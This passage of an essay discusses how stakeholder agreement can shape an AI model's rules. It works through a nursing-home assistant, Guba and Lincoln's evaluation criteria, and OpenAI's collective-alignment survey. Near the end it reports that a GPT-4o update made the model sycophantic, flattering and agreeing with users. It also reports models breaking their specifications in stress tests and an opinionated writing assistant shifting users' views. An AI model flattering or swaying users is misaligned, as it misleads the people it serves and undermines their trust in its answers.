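All these methods compress what people said, and some researchers now think they don't need to compress it as much. Developers can train a model on long documents, including stories about how an assistant behaves, before teaching it to answer users. Early experiments, mostly with stories written by other models, have had promising but mixed results. Communities could write such stories themselves. A story could include the resident's whole morning, with the scrubbing, the breakfast and her embarrassment. From it, the model might learn that people say such things in confidence, without anyone having labelled them as complaints.

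This is an attractive way to preserve what a practice means to people, but training compresses the stories too, and nobody can tell afterwards what the model learned from them. The stories of the man who lay on the floor until morning and the woman who feels reported on would push the model in opposite directions, with no record of which had more effect. People who enjoy telling stories would have more influence than people who don't. A detailed story can also identify someone. If it mentions a person who scrubs too hard, everyone in the home will know who that is.

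An assistant's behavior is easier to contest under a short, explicit rule. If the rule is that Anna must not see a remark about her, and she sees it, the resident can show that the assistant broke the rule. *Chain of Alignment* likewise favors precise rules because people can judge more objectively whether a model follows them. But a short rule can still be vague. For example, nobody could prove that an assistant had broken the principle "always do the right thing."

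The home can use both rules and stories. It needs explicit rules for anything a resident may have to complain about, above all who receives a message and when. Stories can show what the rules are for, and testers can take prompts from the stories. The specification should also state that if a story seems to conflict with a rule, the rule applies until the groups have changed one or the other. Otherwise, a manager in a dispute could pick whichever suited him.

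## Checking the specification with the people it came from

The nursing home now has a draft of 40 rules, with stories attached. Before the assistant starts following them, somebody should check whether the residents and staff recognise what they said. Guba and Lincoln offer two sets of criteria for judging an evaluation. One is modelled on the standards of conventional research, such as validity and reliability, and the other follows from constructivism itself. They wrote the criteria for evaluations and evaluation reports, but the same criteria can apply to a specification that grew out of an evaluation, provided somebody has kept the evidence.

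### Reading the rules back

Credibility is roughly what other researchers call internal validity, meaning that a study's conclusions hold for the people and place it examined. Guba and Lincoln consider the most important evidence of credibility to be the member check, in which the investigator takes her interpretation back to the people it describes so that they can correct it. The circles already contain many such checks, because respondents comment on the evaluator's latest account. The draft needs another one because an evaluator, a manager and a software firm have reworded everything since the residents last heard it.

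A resident who hears the rule "If a resident criticises a care worker, ask whether she wants anyone to hear about it" read out will probably nod. She can judge it much better if the evaluator types in her own remark about being scrubbed too hard and shows her how the assistant responds. The evaluator should keep the wording the resident heard, the example, her correction and the change that followed, not just a line in the minutes such as "residents consulted".

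People also approve things out of politeness. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator plants mistakes in three of fifteen rules, such as sending complaints to the night nurse instead of the deputy manager. Before reading the rules to the residents, she tells them that some contain a mistake. If a resident catches all three, her approval of the other twelve is some evidence that she agrees with them. If most residents approve the planted mistakes as well, the wording is too difficult or the session too long, and the evaluator has to start again with fewer rules.

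The 98 people who were in none of the circles should hear the draft too. They may notice a rule that makes no sense on their corridor, though they can't confirm that the draft reflects their views, because nobody asked what they thought.

Guba and Lincoln list other evidence of credibility: a long stay at the site, persistent observation, criticism from an outside colleague, and negative case analysis. In negative case analysis, the investigator reworks a hypothesis until it also covers the cases that contradicted it. For example, an investigator who believes that residents dislike messages to staff would have to rework that hypothesis to cover the man who lay on the floor until morning.

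### What the investigator expected to find

The evaluator may have heard mainly what she expected to hear, and a member check will not always reveal this, since people can only correct what she shows them. In Guba and Lincoln's safeguard, progressive subjectivity, she writes down beforehand what she expects to find and keeps comparing her account with those notes as it develops. Other people can make the same comparison.

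Suppose the evaluator wrote down three expectations before her first interview and gave a dated copy to a colleague. She expected residents to care most about consent, care workers to want fewer messages, and managers to resist telling residents what the messages contain. Instead, residents cared more about who reads the messages than about consent, care workers wanted to hear about every fall, and managers agreed at the first joint meeting to let residents hear what the assistant passes on.

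It is reassuring that at least one of the investigator's three expectations was wrong, though an investigator could cheat by recording expectations that she knows to be silly. If all three had been right, she might have been biased, or she might have known nursing homes well. Whoever rechecks the recordings should then look for remarks that don't fit her expectations well and are missing from her account. Comparing her expectations with what residents say is most useful during the interviews. If she notices after the fourth resident that every topic on her list was in her notes beforehand, she can still change her questions.

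### Transfer and audits

Guba and Lincoln leave it to the people who receive a report to judge whether its findings hold elsewhere, which they call transferability, whereas conventional researchers try to show this themselves. The investigator must describe the setting in enough detail for readers to compare it with their own. For example, the company that sells the assistant might want to use the nursing home's rules in 300 other homes. A manager elsewhere would need to know that a nurse here usually arrives within five minutes, because a rule about keeping small falls quiet may be reckless in a home with one nurse for three buildings.

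Two further criteria, dependability and confirmability, need an outside auditor. To check dependability, the auditor reads the record of the inquiry for the decisions about method and the reasons for them. If she asks why two disputed items had to wait, she should find the ranking and the budget that explain it. To check confirmability, she traces claims back to their sources and inspects how the investigator condensed the raw material. In the home, she would pick a rule and look for the remark it came from, or for the outsider who added it.

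She should check every rule. Suppose that 5 of the 40 have no source, and she draws 10 at random. The chance that she misses all five is

35/40 × 34/39 × … × 26/31 ≈ 0.22

So she would miss them all more than a fifth of the time, and reading 30 more rules takes an afternoon.

A specification can pass both audits and still be bad, for instance if every remark behind it came from residents who get on well with the managers. Guba and Lincoln themselves consider this first set of criteria not fully adequate, because it imitates positivist research. The criteria also have a practical limitation, since they test the investigator's work and show little about what the participants got out of it.

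### What participants gained

Guba and Lincoln's second set of criteria consists of fairness and four kinds of authenticity. Fairness requires the evaluator to find all the competing constructions, bring them into the open and take them into account in the result. A reader can test for fairness by checking whether the specification states both positions on each of the four items that the home left open, in words that each position's supporters accept.

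Ontological authenticity is the extent to which each person's construction has become better informed and more sophisticated. The evidence comes from comparing what that person said at the beginning and at the end. A resident who began with "it tells on me" might finish by explaining which remarks go to the nurse, which to the deputy manager and which to no one. The evaluator shouldn't make this comparison alone, because she may mistake agreement with herself for sophistication. The criterion applies to her too, so she should be able to name something she has learned.

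Educative authenticity means that people understand one another's constructions better, even if they are no more tolerant of them. For example, a care worker can explain why a resident wants a fall kept quiet, and the resident can say whether the explanation is right. Huebner and Betts tried the method with young people and their community, and had difficulty showing that participants had learned anything. Recording such explanations before and after might have helped.

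The other two kinds of authenticity concern action. An evaluation has catalytic authenticity if it prompts people to do something, such as cancelling a former employee's password. It has tactical authenticity if it leaves participants able to act on their own. To test this, a resident could try to get her own setting changed three months after the evaluator has gone. The home passes if this takes her one conversation with the deputy manager, but fails if she needs to telephone the evaluator, even if she learned a lot from the evaluation.

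### OpenAI's survey about the Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to compare its Model Spec with the public's judgement. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 preselected prompts rather than reading the Model Spec itself. The prompts covered matters on which people may reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses and gave their reasons. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good response and could write their own.

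A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its reading of the Spec. Where the Spec doesn't settle which of two responses is better, such a model may choose the one people usually like. The 80% would then include agreement due to the model's training rather than the Spec.

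An average can also hide a minority. Suppose that nine tenths of the participants agree with the ranker 84% of the time and the remaining tenth only 44% of the time:

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 44% = 75.6% + 4.4% = 80%

Among 1,000 people, the smaller group would have 100 members. If the figure counts pairs of responses, a coin toss would match their preferences 50% of the time, which is more often than the ranker would. The average would be the same if everybody agreed with the ranker 80% of the time. OpenAI broke its figure down by section of the Spec, which shows where people disagreed with the ranker, but only a breakdown by person or group can distinguish these two cases.

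The researchers drafted changes in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the wording that improved the ranker's agreement with participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

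Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, one adopted change clarified that the assistant may write persuasive political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician. The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains that wording.

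OwnYourAI also describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and product work first. The October edition still restricted both kinds of content.

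OpenAI has a good objection to tailoring political content to the user. In a Model Spec example, a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. If the assistant tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get such arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Participants who judged single responses had little reason to think of this, but OpenAI could have explained it to them and asked whether they still wanted tailored content. Some would probably have changed their minds, and the others might have had an answer to the objection.

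### How the survey does on the tests

OpenAI didn't set out to meet Guba and Lincoln's criteria, and an online survey could hardly meet all of them. The survey does fairly well on confirmability because OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can compare the proposals with what people wrote, although they can't follow the internal review in the same way. The adopted wording is some evidence of catalytic authenticity.

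The survey's main weakness is credibility. OpenAI admits that it did not validate the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says that finding out would require asking people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour, which would have been a member check. Having a model judge whether people's reasons support a proposal takes less work, but it can't reveal that a participant had something else in mind.

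The omission matters even for changes that look harmless. OpenAI called a proposal a clarification if the Spec's principles already implied what participants wanted, and a change of principle if they did not. Only the participants could confirm that they wanted only a clarification.

The choice of prompts also limited what the survey could find. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, explains that the prompts came from scenarios covering principles in the Model Spec, such as "Be empathetic" and "Express uncertainty". This primed participants to think about subjects the Spec already covered. They could write their own criteria, but concerns the Spec didn't cover had little chance to come up.

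On fairness, OpenAI worked mainly with preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements for later research. Participants didn't talk to one another, so the survey gave them little opportunity to understand opposing views. It also gave them no way to act on the result, which raises the question of who should make the final decision.

### What developers have done since

Hitzig and colleagues published the participants' criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria, some of them contradictory, for 986 prompts. The core version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

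One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion says the model should include relevant Islamic context, while another says it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version contains neither criterion, so a developer who used only that version would not learn that people had disagreed about whether to bring up religion. Because both versions are published, an auditor can see what the core version leaves out.

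The full version's scoring favours the researchers' ready-made criteria. Each criterion's weight is its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. When a participant wrote her own criterion, only she rated it, so its weight is at most 10 × 1 = 10 unless other people happened to write the same thing.

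To test the criteria, the researchers invited 685 of the original participants back and recruited 297 new ones. The participants ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of pairs. The difference is partly because combining the rankings removes much of the disagreement between individuals. The returning participants did not review the proposed changes to the Spec, so this test wasn't the missing member check.

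OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post from March, describes how the company usually revises the Spec. Any employee can comment on it or propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Public feedback, problems found during development, new policies and new products prompt most updates. The post mentions that OpenAI is investing in collective alignment but reports no new study with participants. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often people could reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely, though these people were mostly its own staff.

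With the post, OpenAI released test scenarios for checking whether its models follow the Spec. These tests are necessary, but a model could pass all of them while following a rule that participants would have rejected. Publishing the Spec helps outsiders more directly, because a user who dislikes an answer can find out whether OpenAI intended it.

In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles chosen by the public. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. This kind of expert review resembles Guba and Lincoln's outside critic more than a member check, because a philosopher who can find a contradiction in a draft still can't confirm what somebody else meant.

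### The case for asking fewer people

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to give input. The company's Collective Alignment team grew out of this programme, according to the news site OODA Loop. The moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues was one of the ten projects.

Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, examined the program's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and spoke or wrote to members of six teams. They found that most projects resembled one another because the call had asked for online procedures that could scale, with at least 500 participants. Most teams assumed that a representative sample of the public should discuss one general model, through one procedure, and end up agreeing on abstract principles.

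Some teams departed from this pattern. Case Law for AI asked people to judge responses to particular situations, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment, and varied details like the location. Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace its output to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could be credited and paid. Recursive Public used statements as a starting point for in-person discussion. These examples support Moats and Ganguly's claim that the usual design was a choice.

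Moats and Ganguly also object that the results weren't binding, and they quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research". The phrase describes the absence of tactical authenticity quite well, though it is a little harsh on a pilot, and Moats and Ganguly accept that a company works under constraints.

Moats and Ganguly's own alternative was a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. The teachers asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions, and one result used the sentence about the quick brown fox. The moderator suspected that it was too Western, but a teacher saw no problem. At the moderator's suggestion, ChatGPT replaced the fox with a sentence about Durga Puja, a festival celebrated in the city. After a long pause and some chuckling, a teacher said it would make the pupils smile. Moats and Ganguly asked why, but still weren't sure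 whether the teachers found the sentence charming or clumsy.

One teacher worried that ChatGPT might produce similar quizzes all over the country, so that pupils could predict the questions. Moats and Ganguly had expected cultural stereotypes to be the main problem, and they attribute this expectation to their own academic background. Their account shows why progressive subjectivity is useful, because readers can see both what the researchers expected and that the teachers told them something else.

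A few teachers recruited through personal networks can't show how common the worry is, and nobody compared the focus group with a survey of similar teachers. A small group can also miss a concern entirely. If one person in ten has a particular concern, a random group of twelve has about a 72% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹²). A survey of 1,000 people will include about 100 of them, but it has to give them a chance to mention the concern. Moats and Ganguly don't think organisers have to choose between small groups and large ones, and suggest that larger groups could vote on problems and experiences instead of principles. The nursing home could let its circles identify the problems, then ask all 125 people which ones they share.

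### Signs that something went wrong

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Participants never checked the draft | The record contains approvals from staff or a model, but no corrections from participants |
| Approval was only politeness | People also approve the planted mistakes |
| The investigator found what she expected | Her earlier notes match the findings, and the recordings contain remarks that fit neither |
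| The questions were too narrow | Every finding falls under a heading that the organisers supplied |
| A rule has no source | Nobody can connect it to a participant's remark or name the outsider who added it |
| An average hides a minority | Agreement in one group is far below the overall figure |
| Editing removed a disagreement | The original comments conflict, but the final list doesn't |
| The rules don't fit a new setting | Staff there can't say how it resembles the original one |
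| Participants gained no influence | They can't change a setting or reopen a question without the evaluator |

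## What stakeholder agreement justifies and what it leaves out

Suppose the nursing home's specification passes all these checks. A woman who moves in the following month dislikes one of its rules, and a manager tells her everybody agreed to it. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the manager thinks the agreement proves.

### From agreement to authority

The manager's argument has three premises. The people the rule affects took part, in person or through representatives. They heard one another fairly and knew the relevant facts, and they agreed. She concludes that the assistant should follow the rule, but this could mean several things. A rule is correct if it is what the assistant ought to do, all things considered. It is legitimate if the home has the right to apply it, even to people who dislike it and even if it turns out to be a poor rule. People accept it if they go along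 with it.

The premises establish acceptance, at least by the people who agreed and until they change their minds, but not correctness. Suppose the representatives have seen all the evidence and agree that the assistant should tell nobody when a resident says she wants to die, because they value privacy that highly. They could still be wrong. To rule that out, the manager would have to add the premise that whatever informed people agree on is right.

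Legitimacy requires a weaker additional premise, that a fair hearing gives the home a right to decide for the people it heard. Most people believe something like this about a town council, which can adopt a bad bus timetable without exceeding its powers. A good rule can also lack legitimacy. If a manager imposes the same rule the groups would have chosen, without consulting them, the rule is just as good, but residents can still object to how it was made. The new resident has a similar complaint, since nobody heard her. The home can answer it by giving her a way to reopen the rule, but not by pointing to last month's agreement.

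| What the manager concludes | What she has to add | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the rule | Nothing, for those who agreed | Somebody changes her mind |
| The rule is legitimate | A fair hearing gives the home a right to decide | Somebody with a stake had no say and has no way to object |
| The rule is correct | Informed people who agree are right, or usually right | A reason that everyone overlooked |

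The usual argument that groups tend to be right is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each of the eleven representatives has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least six of them are right is

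Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. With all 125 people in the home, the chance would be about 99%. But if each person were right only 40% of the time, the figures would be 25% and 1%, so a bigger crowd would just be more reliably wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the Condorcet jury theorem as one argument for letting the people affected decide how AI systems should behave. They object that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, though weaker versions exist, and that it applies to experts too. Five ethicists who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% by majority vote, which is higher than the eleven representatives' accuracy. The theorem also fits negotiation poorly, because negotiators are meant to influence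 one another. Discussion may make each person more likely to be right, but if all eleven rely on the same summary by the evaluator, their votes are closer to a single vote than to eleven independent ones.

### Relativism and its critics

The theorem assumes that there is a right answer to find, so Guba and Lincoln can't use it. Torres Cuello reports that in their 1989 book they treat truth as a matter of consensus among informed and sophisticated people, rather than a match with objective reality. This seems to remove the difference between agreement and correctness, because there is nothing beyond the agreement for people to be wrong about.

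Guba and Lincoln deny that their relativism means "anything goes". They point to their quality criteria and expect a new construction to improve on the old one in four respects. It should fit, by taking in both older and newer meanings, and work, by explaining what happens. It should also be relevant, by helping people solve their main problems or at least define them better, and open to further change. The residents feared that their sons could read the messages, but this didn't explain why the access list contained no relatives. The later account, in which a former employee's password still worked, explained the whole list.

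This is a reasonable reply to the charge that relativists must treat all constructions as equally good, but it isn't clear that relativists can consistently give it. The password opened the messages whatever anyone in the home believed, and that seems to be why the second account was better. Guba and Lincoln could answer that people also interpret access lists. But then "better informed" only means having more interpretations, and it is hard to see why that should make an account better, since conspiracy theorists have many interpretations too.

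They could fall back on the idea that good constructions help people solve problems, which requires no theory of reality. But people have different problems. Managers who see residents mainly as a source of insurance claims may have a construction that fits everything they know, explains what happens, helps with their main problem and stays open to revision.

Relativism doesn't give those managers a reason to invite the residents either. Even if no construction is truer than another, it doesn't follow that everybody deserves a hearing, or that the strongest party may do as it likes. Guba and Lincoln base inclusion on moral judgements instead. They make willingness to share power a condition of entry, and they reject evaluations that favour managers as unfair and disempowering to other stakeholders. These judgements are good, but a relativist can't tell a manager who rejects them that he is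 mistaken, only that he hasn't met the conditions for taking part.

In a 1995 article on the rhetoric and practice of fourth-generation evaluation, James Heap distinguished cognitive from social constructionism. Roughly, the first is about how individuals build their own understanding of the world, and the second is about how people produce shared meanings and institutions by dealing with one another. On the cognitive view, an agreement means that eleven people have come to think alike, which gives none of them a duty to the others. On the social view, an agreement can be something like a promise, which does create duties. However, people have also made a manager's authority to dismiss a care worker together, and a circle can't remove that authority just by reinterpreting it.

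In 1996, Richard Laughlin and Jane Broadbent proposed redesigning the method so that it could be used to evaluate public-sector reforms in Britain. The original method was hard to apply to these reforms because ministers had decided on them before any evaluator talked to teachers or doctors, and did not need to sign a power-sharing contract. If an evaluation can start only after those in power agree to share it, people won't get one where they need it most.

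Some critics think the method's features are necessary but not sufficient, and want to bring back parts of conventional evaluation. Guba and Lincoln warn that mixing scientific and constructivist assumptions in one study may well produce nonsense. But Torres Cuello uses their procedure without adopting their relativism, and argues that people can benefit from it without holding a particular view of reality. She seems to be right. The evaluator in the nursing home mixed the two sets of assumptions by checking the passwords and also asking residents how it felt to be reported on, and the result made sense.

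### Two moral theories, one procedure

Anyone who drops the relativism still has to explain what the agreement is for. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them, can use the circles to learn about what is right. Residents know what it is like to live with the assistant, care workers know what a night with three falls is like, and the confrontation exposes bad arguments on both sides. The realist treats the final agreement as evidence that is only as good as the reasons behind it. She would give little weight to a bargain in which each side traded one item for another, because people can do that without learning anything about what is right.

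A metaethical constructivist holds that people's acceptance of a moral claim under certain conditions would make it true. She can treat the same circles as an imperfect version of those conditions and ask how far each meeting fell short. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The evaluator could borrow this idea by asking each representative which rule she would choose if she might wake up tomorrow as a resident, a night nurse or a manager. A constructivist can also take absent people into account if her theory counts what they would accept.

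Suppose we learn after the final meeting that a manager had hinted at job cuts. The realist now has less evidence that the rule is right, because the care workers may not have said what they thought, but the rule may still be right. The constructivist no longer has her reason for thinking that the meeting resembled the right conditions. Both would hold the meeting again without the threat. They differ in that only the realist could call an agreement reached under perfect conditions mistaken. No nursing home offers perfect conditions, so they could work together for years before this difference mattered.

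### Coercion and the alternative of expert rule

Steingrüber and Baum start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer. A developer that could prove its rules were correct would have what Steingrüber and Baum call a theoretical justification for imposing them. Since nobody has such a proof, supporters of democratic approaches hope to supply a political justification instead, namely that the people affected had a say. The rival approach, which Steingrüber and Baum call epistocratic, bases the decision on ethical theories or leaves it to experts in ethics.

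Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for the democratic approach is about coercion. An AI system rarely gives orders, but it can stop people from doing what they want, as when a personal assistant refuses to buy meat. If this is coercion, the people who chose the system's rules are responsible, and the machine is only their means. Supporters of the democratic approach then have to show that AI rules can really coerce users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent or justify it in some other way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with every step.

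Whether a refusal coerces the user depends on her alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, she is no worse off than a customer in a vegan supermarket. So experts could avoid coercing people by ensuring that several differently designed systems are available. This argument is convincing for shopping, but not for the nursing home, because a 90-year-old can't easily move out over a rule about messages at night, and the case for giving people a say is strongest where they can't leave.

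Experts can also use decision rules made for moral uncertainty. One of these, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The expert gives each moral view a probability and scores each option by how good it would be if that view were true. Suppose she gives 60% to a view that puts privacy first, on which reporting a harmless fall scores −10, and 40% to a view that puts safety first, on which reporting it scores 20. Keeping quiet scores 0 on both. The expected score of reporting is

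0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2

so the assistant should report the fall. If the probabilities were 70% and 30%, the score would be −1 and the assistant should keep quiet. This makes the expert's reasoning admirably clear, but residents will want to know where the 20 came from. Putting two moral views on one scale is itself a moral judgement, and people who disagree about falls will probably disagree about that too. Steingrüber and Baum add that the answer is only as well justified as the decision rule behind it, and that supporters of democracy might call it the wrong kind of justification altogether.

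The democratic approach has a bootstrapping problem because every vote or discussion needs rules, such as counting all votes equally, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. They can't settle that disagreement by voting. Guba and Lincoln's demand that everyone share power is open to the same objection. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to govern a system. Somebody then has to add the missing rules, which again risks coercion. In the home, the agreed items wouldn't settle what the assistant should do about a harmless fall, and any interim setting would bind people who had never accepted it as right.

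Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be sufficient alone. They suggest combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose values are too uniform. The work consists of identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong they are, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could supply the reasons, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which combination suits which case. Expert vetoes need particular care, because a vetoed reason can't affect the verdict, however strongly the public feels about it.

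### Future people and animals

Even a well-run process can't include people who don't exist yet. Somebody on the waiting list can speak for next year's residents, but the home can't identify who will live there in 2070. If the home lets the supplier keep recordings for fifty years, the people most affected may be the residents' great-grandchildren, because the recordings contain their family's secrets.

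In 2015, organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as though they were living in 2060. These groups made different proposals from the groups that planned as themselves, and many of their proposals survived the later negotiation between the two sides. So people can be prompted to think further ahead, though nobody can yet check whether they correctly guessed what residents will want in 2060. The home could run a similar exercise on any rule whose effects are hard to undo, and should prefer rules that later residents can change.

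Animals can't take part in eliciting stakeholder values. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in *AI Ethics* (2022) that work on the ethics of AI seldom mentioned animals, although AI systems affect them too, for instance on factory farms. A chatbot that advises farmers on housing hens affects a great many hens. Scientists can get good evidence about some of what a hen wants by letting her choose between two floors, or by measuring how heavy a door she will push to reach a nest. But she can't agree to a rule, or do a member check to confirm that people have understood her. A human advocate could therefore misrepresent hens for years without the hens being able to object. Rules about animals have to rest on outside evidence and moral argument, whatever the human participants agree.

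### New cases and effects at scale

A resident tells the assistant that her son is pressing her to change her will. None of the 40 rules mentions wills, and nobody raised the subject in the circles. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) call this risk "unforeseen instantiation", a phrase from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People can't anticipate every situation an autonomous system will get into, and the more it can do by itself, the more such situations there are.

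Rules that people agreed on in one setting can also go wrong in another. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) criticise projects that collect universal principles without saying what the system is for. They quote a rule from the STELA focus groups that a chatbot shouldn't pretend to know the user personally. This is sensible for most assistants, but it would spoil a computer game character meant to be the player's old friend. Peter and Devlin want developers to settle the system's use first and then consult the people it concerns.

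That reduces the number of surprises but won't prevent the one about the will. For such cases, the home can write a general instruction to ask the resident what she wants, avoid any step she can't reverse (unless somebody is in danger), and bring the type of case to the next meeting. The last step fits Guba and Lincoln's view that an evaluation only pauses. Until the groups have discussed wills, the managers shouldn't tell anyone that the residents agreed to what the assistant did.

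Other effects can't be seen in any single case. In Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, about 300 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with the model's ideas as more creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another. Every writer could be pleased with her own story without being able to notice the similarity.

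Stakeholders at a nursing home could agree that the assistant should call an ambulance if nobody answers within five minutes. One needless call a month is a minor problem for the home. If 300 homes in a region adopt the rule, the ambulance service gets 300 needless calls a month, about ten a day, and someone who lives in none of those homes may wait longer for an ambulance. A supplier can introduce such a rule in a few homes first and measure its effects, but it has to include the effects on the ambulance service, which wasn't a stakeholder when there was only one home.

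### Changing values and communities that never meet

People's values change, and McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous systems may shape those values as well as act on them. They define value alignment as an ongoing process for managing such difficulties. Jakesch and colleagues tested a small version of this effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey right after the task. Because the survey was immediate, the study doesn't show that the change lasted.

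This makes a second round of agreement harder to interpret. If residents object to the messages this year and accept them after two years with the assistant, they may have learned that the messages help, or the assistant may have talked them into accepting them. The home could also ask people who have just moved in, and compare their reasons with the record from the first round. If the long-standing residents can name an experience the newcomers haven't had, such as a night when a message brought help, their change of mind deserves more trust.

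Agreement within each community also doesn't resolve conflicts between communities. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) collected about 40 million decisions worldwide on whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Most favoured the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers on a website, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a carmaker with one set of rules can't follow both preferences, and the people who hold them have never discussed them with each other.

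Suppose a second nursing home, where families visit daily, agrees unanimously that daughters should hear about every fall, while the first home has agreed just as firmly that relatives shouldn't read the messages. Separate settings for each home work until one night nurse covers both and has to remember which rule applies to each resident's family. Representatives of two homes can meet to work out their differences, but 1,000 communities form 499,500 pairs, too many for each pair to meet.

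Peter and Devlin don't think a single consensus is possible or desirable. They note that OpenAI acknowledged in its early work on learning from human feedback that no system could suit everyone's preferences at once. Such training also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which pushes everybody towards the preferences of the group that supplied the feedback. Peter and Devlin would rather let conflicting values coexist, partly by adapting models to particular communities and uses. This is a good remedy when each community's choice affects mainly its own members, but when it affects others, as with cars on a shared road, somebody still has to decide between the conflicting values.

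### The developer's last word

A developer can ignore participants' principles even when the participants all agree on them. Peter and Devlin report that after its 2023 experiment with public principles, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's for its later models, despite acknowledging a low overlap between its own constitution and the public's. The adopted principle concerned respect for people with disabilities. Anthropic had estimated that about half the ideas overlapped, so it may have considered some of the other principles already covered. But the public couldn't check that judgement or appeal against it.

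Peter and Devlin place this project, STELA and several others at the consultative end of participation, where people provide input but have no power over the final model. They also warn of "participation-washing", Sloane and colleagues' term for using people's work to appear inclusive without giving them real influence.

A developer sometimes has good reason to decline a result. Participants may ask for something illegal or technically impossible, or something that would harm people who weren't there. The developer's final say is objectionable because the developer can use it without giving a reason. It could instead publish every result with its decision and reasons, and let participants reply before the decision takes effect. It could also commit in advance to adopting whatever people decide on a limited set of questions, as the nursing home can do for certain settings. Peter and Devlin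 also point to models whose trained parameters anyone can download, which a community can adapt without the original developer's permission. The community then needs money and skills, and Peter and Devlin acknowledge that such strategies can't replace wider social change.

### From the written rule to the trained model

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish the normative problem of deciding which rules an AI system should follow from the technical problem of making it follow them. They criticise other writers for presenting training methods as answers to the normative problem, since a developer can use the same methods to instil rules chosen by a public vote or by three professors. Stakeholder agreement can help only with the normative problem, so a model may still behave differently from the text they all accepted.

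In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them to please them, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against this. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. No change to the written rule would have prevented this, because the rule was right and the training worked against it.

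In other cases the specification's text is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, and gave them to twelve models from several companies. The models' answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Some of these differences are unsurprising because the companies have different rules. But OpenAI's own models also broke OpenAI's specification several times as often on the requests where they disagreed most with one another. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or leave too much open. Stakeholders could usefully discuss such requests, because they show where an agreed text doesn't yet settle how a model should respond.

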